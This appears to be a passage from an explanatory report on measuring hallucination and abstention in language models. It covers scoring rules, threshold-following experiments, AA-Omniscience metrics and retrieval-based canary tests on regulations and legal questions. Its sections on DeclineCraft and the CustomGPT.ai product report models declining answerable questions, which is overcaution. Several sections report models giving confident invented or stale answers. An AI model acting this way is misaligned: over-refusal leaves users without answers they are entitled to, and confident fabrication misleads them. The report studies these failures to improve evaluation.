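All eight scores are negative, so each model would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question. The accuracy figures assume that the model answered every question. If it abstained on some, it lost the same number of points over fewer answers, so its accuracy on those answers must have been lower. At a threshold of 0.9, no model was right on more than about 80% of the questions it answered, although answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

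Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. They still did not abstain enough, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The study is not a ranking of the models, since it used default settings and ignored differences in cost. All four models came out in 2025, and the questions concern established facts that a model could have learned, so the questions are closer to the controls in a post-cutoff test than to the probes.

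### Abstaining more without following the rule

A model could abstain more under a stated scoring rule because it compares its chance of being right with the threshold, or because the prompt mentions abstaining. Moon set out to separate these two explanations, and counts a model as complying with the threshold if it answers when its own probability of being correct exceeds *t* and abstains otherwise. To comply, a model needs a way to abstain, a usable estimate of that probability, and a decision that compares the estimate with *t*.

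The main tests used 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages in the training of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule. In half of the conditions, Moon added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 trivia and general-knowledge questions.

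| Rule in the prompt | Without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| *t* = 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| *t* = 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| *t* = 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, adding a line that names the abstention reply raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which multiplies the penalty by nine, lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the added line, the higher threshold lowered it by 5.5 points.

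Other wording changes also had more effect than the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

The models abstained 91% of the time under a strict rule (middle of the right-hand column) and just as often under a lenient one. An evaluator who ran only the strict condition might well conclude that the models were weighing the risk. This mistake is especially easy to make in a post-cutoff test, because abstaining is the right reply to nearly every probe, so a model that abstains for a bad reason still gets full marks.

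The flat rate would be rational if a model believed that nearly all its answers had less than a 50% chance of being right, because it should then abstain at all three thresholds. Moon accepts that the decisions made with the added line mostly fit this explanation, but such beliefs would be far too pessimistic. Moon used the known results to convert the models' assessments of their own answers into probabilities, and found that the models could have answered 46% of the questions at *t* = 0.5 and been right on 71% of those.

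The decisions made without the added line are harder to justify. If a model has fixed beliefs and follows the rule, any question it declines at a threshold of 0.5 it should also decline at 0.9. On average, 13.5% of a checkpoint's questions broke this pattern at least once across five thresholds, and for one checkpoint 40.1% did. Some of these reversals may be noise, and the stated threshold might itself have changed what a model believed.

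Moon then supplied the probability that the model's answer was correct, so the model didn't have to estimate anything. The prompt showed the question, the model's own answer and this probability, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. With a probability of 80%, for example, the model should give the answer at *t* = 0.5 and withhold it at *t* = 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Their average rose to 0.182 when the prompt left out the actual question and answer. A failure to apply the threshold would explain the low score, but some of the models also gave weight to their own assessment of the answer, so the test doesn't fully isolate that failure.

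### How far the result reaches

These small models have little factual knowledge. When forced to answer, they got 35% to 61% of the main questions right. When Moon gave the four finished models 200 questions from a revised SimpleQA with no rule stated, they got 6% to 11% right. A model that is nearly always wrong should nearly always abstain, so changing the threshold can have little effect on its abstention rate. Moon checked this with other open models that abstained 38% to 66% of the time, and the higher threshold still raised their abstention rates by at most 3.4 points.

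Size seems to help a little. In three model families, the larger model responded more when the prompt supplied the probability. OLMo 2 32B scored +0.33 at *t* = 0.75, well above constant abstention. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 on the supplied-probability test, but its abstention rate on its own answers was only 3.4 points higher at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5. Apparently, a model that can apply a rule to a given probability won't necessarily apply it to its own uncertainty.

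The four leading models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose, so Moon's flat line doesn't describe them. But nobody has shown that their abstention matches the threshold. The *Nature* study did not vary the abstention line separately from the threshold, and its negative scores show that the models' decisions were poorly matched to the stakes. Moon also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o was more cautious than the threshold required, abstaining on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. It seems fair to take a method and a warning from Moon, and to leave open how current models would do.

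Training does not easily solve this problem. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others. It answered 17% of questions at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, although a higher threshold should make it answer less often. At 0.75 it answered 1%. When Moon put the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered more than 93%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining, but Moon ran that experiment only once.

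### Checking for threshold-following with old and new rules

Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. Post-cutoff probes can measure only the abstention rate. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing a new deadline correctly, it should abstain at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, so a model that follows the threshold looks the same as one that abstains regardless.

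The controls need to vary in difficulty to show whether the model responds to the threshold. They might range from the old 60-day HIPAA limit, which a model should have learned well, to a fee in a little-known state regulation, which it may have learned only partly. The evaluator asks every probe and control at all three thresholds, with the same abstention line each time. As the threshold rises, a model that follows the rule will keep abstaining on the probes and answering the easy controls, but will stop answering the hard ones. Its accuracy on the controls it still answers should also rise. Any control that it declines at 0.5 and answers at 0.9 counts against it.

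The test should also include a run with the abstention line but no threshold. If that run has the same abstention rate as the others, the abstentions come from the line rather than the threshold.

### Stating the rule or applying it afterwards

An evaluator can state the scoring rule in the prompt, or leave it out and subtract the penalty only when scoring. The two methods measure different abilities, and there are good reasons to use each.

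Stating the scoring rule in the prompt is partly a matter of fairness. Without it, a model has to guess how heavily errors are penalized, and a developer whose model tends to answer can reasonably object to an undisclosed penalty. Kalai and colleagues add that an unstated threshold makes a trade-off unavoidable, since cautious models score better than bold ones when penalties are high and worse when they are low. If the prompt states the threshold, one model could be best at every penalty level. The ranking of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini reversed once both were told that wrong answers carried no penalty, which shows how much default caution can distort a ranking.

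However, people who ask about a filing deadline hardly ever specify a confidence threshold, and Kalai and colleagues concede that unstated rules are closer to real use. Leaving the rule out also avoids the wording effects that dominated Moon's results. It requires fewer runs as well, because the evaluator can score one set of replies at any penalty, as with the German questions above, whereas every stated threshold needs a new run.

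For a test on new regulations, the run without a stated threshold seems the better main result, because the officer in the HIPAA example will see the model's default behavior. A run with a stated threshold is worth adding if a developer can put one in the product's instructions and wants to know whether it will work. The two results should stay in separate columns.

A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. The model always produces an answer, a separate step estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and the product shows it only if the estimate exceeds *t*. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers shown, whereas Moon's models sometimes answered more questions when they applied a higher threshold themselves. Terven and colleagues trained such a selector on 8,000 answers from Qwen3-14B to questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. They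 compared it with a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence, using new TriviaQA questions and averaging the results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The selector showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the simpler filter, and the error rate among the answers shown was 14.5%, compared with 23.0%.

The selector did not carry over well to other questions. On a second collection, NQ-Open, it beat the filter but still scored below always abstaining. Moon found a similar result with a simpler external threshold, calibrated on TriviaQA and applied at 0.75 to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The threshold let through 29% of the answers and also scored below always abstaining.

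This method is likely to struggle with new regulations. A developer has to calibrate the estimate on questions with known answers, which will mostly concern older rules, including the one for which "60 days" was correct. After the amendment takes effect, the model may give the same answer with the same confidence. The estimate would then give the product no reason to withhold the answer, unless the calibration questions included amended rules that the model had not seen.

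### Scoring the stated confidence

A penalty treats all wrong answers alike. An invented deadline costs *k* points whether the model presents it as certain or as a hunch. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used for decades, takes the stated confidence into account. If a model states a probability *q* that its answer is correct, and *y* is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it isn't, the score for that answer is

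(*q* − *y*)².

A lower Brier score is better, and the score for a set of answers is the average of their individual scores. A false citation given with confidence 0.91, the average for fabrications in Alrajeh's test, scores 0.91² ≈ 0.83, close to the maximum of 1. With confidence 0.3, it would have scored 0.09. A correct citation given with confidence 0.95 scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025.

Overstating or understating confidence doesn't pay. Suppose an answer has a true probability *p* of being correct. The expected cost of stating *q* is

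*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

and its slope with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the cost is lowest when *q* equals *p*. For a guess with a 20% chance, stating 0.2 costs 0.16 on average and stating 0.91 costs about 0.66.

The Brier score is closely related to the penalty rule. In the marking scheme that Terven and colleagues use, a wrong answer loses *t* marks, where *t* is the confidence threshold. A product that shows an answer whenever its stated confidence is above *t* would show the false citation, with its stated confidence of 0.91, at every threshold from 0 to 0.91. Adding up the losses over those thresholds gives 0.91²/2, which is half the Brier score. A correct answer works the same way, with a missed gain of 1 − *t* at each threshold above the stated confidence. The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds equally, so the evaluator does not have to choose one value of *k*.

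That makes the probability a useful addition to an abstention score, mainly because it shows whether a user could have been warned. A product can filter out fabrications given a probability of 0.3, but not those given 0.91. The evaluator should ask for the probability in a second message, as Moon did, so that the request can't influence the answer.

The Brier score is a poor substitute for an abstention score, however. An abstention has no answer whose confidence can be scored, so the average usually covers only the questions a model answered. Suppose one model abstains on 39 of 40 probes and invents one deadline with 0.91 confidence, while another gives invented, wrong answers to all 40 with 0.4 confidence. Their Brier scores are 0.83 and 0.16, and since lower is better, the second model wins. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, they score −3 and −120. Terven and colleagues avoid the problem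 by computing the Brier score on the same set of candidate answers for every method, before any threshold removes some. Comparing models this way requires a separate run in which each model has to answer every question.

A model can also get a good Brier score while hallucinating constantly. Kalai and colleagues make this objection to calibration error, a related measure of whether stated probabilities match results. A model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error and a perfect Brier score of 0. The user still receives an invented rule every time and may ignore the stated confidence. Terven and colleagues add that the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a better score may come from either.

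A model's stated confidence may also be a poor predictor of whether it answers. In Moon's tests, the checkpoints were only about 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. A model might report 40% confidence in a deadline and give the deadline anyway, even though the threshold is 90%.

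## A public index that subtracts wrong answers: AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test of factual knowledge with a public ranking, and its main score uses an error penalty of *k* = 1. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched it in November 2025 and still runs it on new releases. Someone choosing a model for compliance work might rely on its scores instead of testing models on new rules.

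### Writing and grading the questions

The original question set in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. The questions come from official documentation and other well-recognized publications, in the latest version where possible.

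An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from these texts, then revised or discarded the poor ones. For example, the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a detail of one web page and not knowledge of the subject. The researchers also tried each question on models from several laboratories to keep the set difficult.

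Every question has a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number. One sample question is which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The answer is Faulkner County.

The models have no tools. The prompt tells them to give just the answer, and to be clear if they don't know it, because that is better than a wrong answer. This is close to the permissive wording of the Norland probe. A language-model grader then compares each reply with the gold answer. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the gold answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, the four possible grades look like this:

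| Grade | Reply | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "24.8" | 1 |
| Partly correct | "25" | 0 |
| Incorrect | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | −1 |
| Not attempted | The model is unsure without checking a source | 0 |

Some of the grading rules would cause problems in a test on regulations. A reply that admits ignorance and then offers a guess counts as not attempted, so "I don't know the November rule, but it could be 25 days" would lose no points. The grading prompt has no rule for a denial such as "HHS has published no such rule", which neither gives a figure nor admits ignorance. The grading also doesn't distinguish stale answers from fabrications, since both count as incorrect.

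Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the original grader because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did. Artificial Analysis switched to Gemini 3 Flash in early 2026 and then to GPT-5.6 Luna in August, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### Two formulas with different denominators

Let *c* be the number of correct replies, *p* the partly correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. The main score is

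Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

which runs from −100 to 100. The second measure is

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

The index divides by all questions, while the hallucination rate divides only by those the model did not get fully right. The rate therefore shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of a model's answers that are false.

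Easy questions raise a model's index but don't change its hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20. Its index is 40 and its hallucination rate is 20/40 = 50%. If the evaluator removes 30 of the questions that the model got right, the index falls to 100 × (30 − 20)/70 ≈ 14, but the rate is still 50%.

The launch results show how far the two measures can diverge. In this table, the share of wrong answers and the first two index scores are calculated from accuracy and hallucination rate.

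| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |

The 48% comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The other published figures are from Jackson and colleagues.

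Haiku abstained far more often than GPT-5, and its hallucination rate was about a third of GPT-5's. But the answers it did give were no more reliable. Excluding partly correct replies, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that no model came close to abstaining on everything, since even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. A model can also rank first with a high hallucination rate. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead that same month with 13 points and a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It got 53% of the questions right, and the 88% applies only to the questions it didn't get right.

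### Rates in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected some others and added new ones. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The index is now called the "Net Score".

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate, version 1.1 |
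|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Artificial Analysis gave the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the figure for Opus 5.5 in October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. The two Gemini rates also appear on its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

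The same results page gives net scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5. Combined with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and Opus about 65%. Opus has the lower net score because it also gave about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with fewer than five for Carbon.

The change of version makes it hard to follow one developer's progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate at maximum effort on the old questions fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the new questions, so it isn't evidence that the later model guesses more.

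Developers also publish their own hallucination rates. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2% in early archived copies and 2% later the same day. Both figures are so far below 51% that OpenAI and Artificial Analysis must be measuring different things. A hallucination rate is of little use to readers who don't know which questions and formula produced it.

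### What happens when the model knows nothing

In a set made only of post-cutoff questions, the model has had no chance to learn any of the answers. If it also never guesses correctly, *c* and *p* are both zero, and the formulas reduce to

hallucination rate = *i*/(*i* + *a*)

index = −100 × *i*/(*i* + *a*).

The fraction *i*/(*i* + *a*) is the share of questions that the model answered, which is its coverage. The hallucination rate therefore equals coverage, and the index equals minus coverage. Both measure only how willing the model is to answer. With 100 post-cutoff questions, the results would be:

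| Behavior | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on every question | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Answers 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% | −10 |
| Answers 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | −50 |
| Answers all 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | −100 |
| Answers all 100 and guesses 20 right | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100% | −60 |

Constant abstention ranks first on both measures. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which would help models that answer often. On these questions, that change would halve the penalties for models that get nothing right and raise the lucky guesser from −60 to −20, but constant abstention would still rank first.

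The last row shows that lucky guesses affect the two measures differently. They raise the index by 40 points, but the hallucination rate stays at 100% because the model never abstained. In general, if a model answers a share *v* of the questions and a share *g* of its guesses are right,

hallucination rate = *v*(1 − *g*)/(1 − *vg*)

index = −100 × *v*(1 − 2*g*).

A model that answers half of the questions and gets one in five of those right would have a hallucination rate of 44% and an index of −30.

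Answerable controls solve this problem for the index but not for the hallucination rate. Take the three systems from the comparison of penalties, each tested on 40 probes and 40 controls:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers controls, abstains on probes | 36 | 4 | 40 | 9% | 40 |
| Answers controls, guesses on probes | 44 | 36 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
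| Abstains on everything | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0% | 0 |

The careful system now has the highest index, but the system that never answers still has the lowest hallucination rate. Something similar may have happened on the first version of AA-Omniscience. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, at 44. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, so it must have abstained on most questions.

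A model that never answers would also earn credit in the company's broader Intelligence Index, which ranks models on nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 points out of 100, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. The model that never answers would get the full 5, while GPT-5's launch results would have earned 4.9 with the same weights.

### Would the score predict answers about new regulations?

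The hallucination rate ignores the questions a model gets right, so it might show what a model does when it lacks an answer well enough to make a separate test on new regulations unnecessary. If each model had a fixed tendency to guess, GPT-6.2 Astra would answer about 59 of 100 post-cutoff questions and Gemini 4 Argon about four.

Artificial Analysis also reports that, across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 had a correlation of 0.991, so the public scores are a good guide to performance on fresh questions of the same kind. But questions about new rules are of a different kind. Fewer than 2% of the original 6,000 questions were about facts that first became public in 2025, so models mostly failed because the facts were obscure rather than new.

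That difference could raise or lower the rate. A model probably hasn't learned to associate any particular county with the Arkansas farm, but it has learned "60 days" for the HIPAA deadline from many sources and may repeat it with confidence. On the other hand, the words "November 2026" are a sign that the rule may be too recent for the model to know, and the farm question contains no such sign. If some models respond more to the date and others to the remembered figure, even the ranking would change.

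There are other reasons for doubt. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so a model's overall score was an uncertain guide to its performance in a particular field, even within the same test. Jackson and colleagues warn that their grouping of models by knowledge and reliability may not hold for other question sets. All their questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British. In Liao's Taiwanese test, GPT-4o-mini was cautious in one task but not in another.

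Settling the question would require testing the same models on both AA-Omniscience and a set of probes about rules published after all of their cutoffs, with matched controls and the same prompt. If the objection is right, each model's coverage on the probes should be close to its hallucination rate. A weaker version requires only that the two measures rank the models in the same order. The comparison should use the hallucination rate on law questions as well as the overall rate, and should count stale answers separately, since the prediction seems most likely to fail on them. It would also need several dozen models, because a correlation based on a dozen is very imprecise, as Pall's rankings showed.

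Artificial Analysis could run an easier check on its own data by comparing GPT-5.1's hallucination rate on the original questions that nobody could have answered before 2025 with its rate on the rest. The model's training data ends in September 2024, so the first group are post-cutoff questions for it. That group has fewer than 120 questions across all six domains, so very few can be about law, and the result would be only a first indication.

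Neither the paper nor the company's methodology page reports either comparison. A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is a good reason to shortlist a model, but a compliance team would still have to test it on new rules.

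## Testing systems that can search or retrieve

Many compliance products search a document store or the web and have a model answer from the passages they find rather than from its memory. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The right reply to the HIPAA question then depends on what the search can reach.

| What the search can reach | Correct reply |
|---|---|
| The November 2026 rule | "45 days, including the extension", with the source |
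| Only the old rule | "My documents give 60 days under the old rule, but they don't include the November 2026 rule." |
| Neither | "My documents don't cover this." |

Abstaining was the best reply in the closed-book test, but it is a failure if the new rule is in the store. The middle row is probably the hardest case, because the search returns an official passage that gives a number of days but no sign that a newer rule exists. An open-book test therefore needs some questions whose answers are in the store and some whose answers are missing.

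### Eighteen questions with no answer in the store

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) call the second kind "knowledge-gap canaries". They took 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of part of SimpleQA, and collected one web document for each. A check showed that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer, and the researchers kept those questions as canaries instead of replacing the documents.

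They uploaded the same 1,000 documents to three commercial products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, and asked every question three times, which gave 54 canary trials per product. Three language models from different developers graded the replies by majority vote. A product lost 4 points for each wrong answer and for any answer to a canary, even a true one.

| Product | Correct, all questions | Abstentions | Accuracy when answering | Canaries answered | Score |
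|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

When the products answered, their accuracy differed by only one percentage point, but their behavior differed far more when the answer was missing. A buyer who looked only at the share of correct answers would choose Gemini, which answered 53 of the 54 canary trials.

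CustomGPT.ai's low canary rate is less impressive because it also declined about 10% of the questions whose answers were in the store, compared with about 2% for OpenAI. In 89% of those cases, its search had returned no sources, so declining was reasonable, but the user still didn't get an answer that the store contained. OpenAI answered about as few canaries and more of the ordinary questions, and it had the highest score at every penalty the researchers tried, from 1 to 9.

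All three researchers disclose that they are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai. They published their logs so that others can recompute the results, and CustomGPT.ai's product came last of the three tested on the main score.

The prompts also differed. The OpenAI and Gemini products received an instruction to rely on the documents, with wording to use when declining. CustomGPT.ai doesn't accept such an instruction with each question, so it never received the part about declining. The researchers discovered this only afterwards. The omission should have put their product at a disadvantage, yet it declined most often. The test still compared one product's default behavior with the behavior of two products that had an explicit instruction to decline.

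Eighteen questions are also very few. The study's 95% intervals run from 13% to 35% for OpenAI, 9% to 29% for CustomGPT.ai and 90% to 99.7% for Gemini. These intervals are too narrow, because the study counts three answers to the same question as separate evidence. If each question counts once, CustomGPT.ai answered 3 of 18 and OpenAI 4 of 18, and the interval for 3 of 18 runs from about 6% to 39%. The data clearly separate Gemini from the other two systems, but there are too few questions to rank OpenAI against CustomGPT.ai.

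### Whether a true answer should count as a violation

Many of the canary answers were true: 33 of Gemini's 53, 6 of OpenAI's 12 and 6 of CustomGPT.ai's 9. The models had presumably learned these facts in training. If only false answers counted, Gemini's violation rate would be 37%, still well above OpenAI's 11% and CustomGPT.ai's 6%, but by a smaller margin.

The choice can also change the ranking. At a penalty of 9, CustomGPT.ai scores 0.65 and Gemini scores 0.59. Without the rule against true canary answers, Gemini would lead by about 0.70 to 0.67. The rule therefore favors the researchers' own product, which is a good reason to examine the argument for the rule.

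Companies buy these products to get answers from their own documents, and users can't check even a true answer from memory against a passage in the store. Do Rosario and colleagues also expect, but didn't test, that a product that does this will invent answers about private contracts or medical records, where the model has no correct memory to use. As an example from regulation, suppose the store contains nothing on patients' access to records, and the officer asks for the current time limit. An answer of "60 days" from memory would be right in December 2026 but wrong after the new rule takes effect in January.

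One argument against requiring answers to keep to the retrieved text is that someone who asks a factual question and gets a true answer has lost little. A general assistant with a search tool is also supposed to combine what it finds with what it learned in training. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of whether a model keeps to the supplied text partly measure how well it follows instructions, so they may not cleanly measure its tendency to hallucinate. In *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), models declined many questions they should have answered when the prompt allowed answers only from the retrieved text.

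The rule seems right for a product whose users are promised sourced answers, as long as the evaluator reports true and false canary answers separately. The disagreement mostly disappears for documents published after the cutoff, because a correct answer when the regulation is missing from the store must come from a lucky guess or a leak.

### Withholding a new regulation

An evaluator can create canaries by leaving a new document out of the store. DeclineCraft does this with the wiki for the video game Minecraft. Thakur and colleagues froze the store at 31 March 2025 and wrote 300 questions from pages created later. They wrote another 700 in the same way from the frozen pages, as answerable controls. They used a second model and a manual review to check that the frozen pages didn't answer the 300. They also put those 300 questions to the tested models without retrieval, to see whether any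 had learned the answers in training.

Models may use both the store and their memory, and should abstain only if neither has the answer. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is 4, but the item is missing from the frozen pages. Gemma 4 31B abstained, noting that the text listed only other materials. Qwen3 32B denied that the item was recognized in the game and said it would therefore provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, working without retrieval, invented a value of 8.

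Across 27 models, some of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, the average rate of correct abstention was:

| Setting | Correct abstention |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% |
| One search | 56.4% |
| Up to two further searches at the model's request | 46.4% |

Related passages seem to help a model detect that information is missing. Further searching undid part of this benefit and raised accuracy on the controls by less than one point. For example, GPT-OSS 120B abstained on a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching again it used a passage about Magma Cubes to answer. A legal product could make the same mistake by using the Security Rule to answer a question about the Privacy Rule.

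To build the same test for the HIPAA rule, an evaluator could:

1. Fill a store with HHS documents from before 19 November 2026, including the old Privacy Rule and the 2021 proposal.
2. Search the store for anything that reveals the new limits, such as a law firm's briefing, and remove it.
3. Ask the probes and the controls about the old rule.
4. Add the new rule and ask everything again in fresh sessions.

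Only one document changes between the runs, so differences in the replies are easier to explain than differences between canaries and unrelated questions.

| New rule withheld | New rule in the store | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | "45 days" | The product works as it should |
| Abstains | Abstains | The search misses the rule, or the product is too cautious |
| "60 days" | "45 days" | The product reads the new rule but doesn't notice when it is missing |
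| "60 days" | "60 days" | The old text or the model's memory wins even when the new rule is available |
| "45 days" | "45 days" | A leak or a lucky guess |

With 40 withheld items, a violation rate of 17.5% would have a confidence interval of about 9% to 32%. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish a product that nearly always answers from one that usually declines. Distinguishing rates as close as OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's would take several hundred items.

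The regulatory version may be easier than the Minecraft one. Thakur and colleagues dropped questions containing a year, a month or a word such as "new", because these are clues that the subject is recent. A probe about an amended rule usually has to include the rule's date, so some products may abstain because of the date alone. Controls with equally prominent dates would help detect this.

An evaluator can't withhold a rule from a system with live web search, because the Federal Register is online. The evaluator can either replace the live search with a saved collection of pages or accept that the test measures only whether the product finds and reads the rule.

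### What search adds on legal questions

Asking the same questions with and without search shows how much the search contributes. An early example, Hugging Face's community article *LLM Hallucinations* (2025), used US Supreme Court cases from that year and reports that every model gave false facts "100% of the time" without search. That figure is a poor measurement because Llama models wrote the questions and reference answers and also analyzed the errors. The grading prompt also labeled the reply without search as the "incorrect answer" and included an instruction to explain what was wrong with it.

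HalluHard uses the paired design with much better checking. Its legal part has 250 questions, 200 from an earlier study of legal research tools and 50 that a language model wrote from past California bar exams. Fan and colleagues ran 100 of them as conversations in which another model asked two follow-up questions. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A grading system then checked up to five claims per reply, reading the full text of the source where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist as cited or didn't fully support it.

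The table gives the share of hallucinated claims for the two models tested both ways, with research questions for comparison.

| Model | Legal, no search | Legal, search | Research, no search | Research, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 35.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% | 84.0% | 29.6% |

Search helped far less with law than with research papers. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions rose slightly with search, though the rise is within the margin of error. Strict legal grading may explain part of the gap, since one wrong year or page number in a citation was enough to fail a claim. Reasoning effort also mattered, as GPT-5.2's legal hallucination rate without search fell to 25.7% at high effort, lower than its rate with search at the default effort.

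For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted bad references separately from unsupported content. With search, Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still didn't support 29.5% of its claims. A test on new regulations should make the same distinction, because a product can link to the real HIPAA rule and still misstate the limit.

A newer paired test shows a much larger benefit from search. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 questions on US law written by practicing lawyers, with an "as of" date where the law might change. A reply passes only if it meets every criterion, about nine per question, and its cited sources check out. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 42.9% of the questions with search and other research tools and 8.7% without them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because without tools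 the model also had to answer in a single step.

The two results are compatible because HalluHard measures how many of the cited claims fail, while Drozdov and colleagues measure whether the whole answer is complete. A model can make few false claims from memory and still leave out an exception the lawyers required. The source check also caught errors the other criteria missed. In 4.3% of all runs with tools, the reply met every other criterion but cited an invalid link or a page that wasn't the authority it claimed.

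### Retrieval from the GDPR and a civil code

The choice of search method can matter as much as the choice of model. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) compared eight systems, which combined two search methods with four models. One method, BM25, matches keywords, and the other, E5, matches meaning. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

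The researchers split each answer into claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it. For four of the systems, the table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim, followed in brackets by the average share of hallucinated claims.

| System | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with keyword search | 20.1% (1.5%) | 8.3% (1.2%) |
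| GPT-5 with meaning-based search | 36.2% (5.6%) | 22.0% (4.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B with keyword search | 29.5% (4.6%) | 45.8% (17.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B with meaning-based search | 48.3% (9.5%) | 32.1% (11.2%) |

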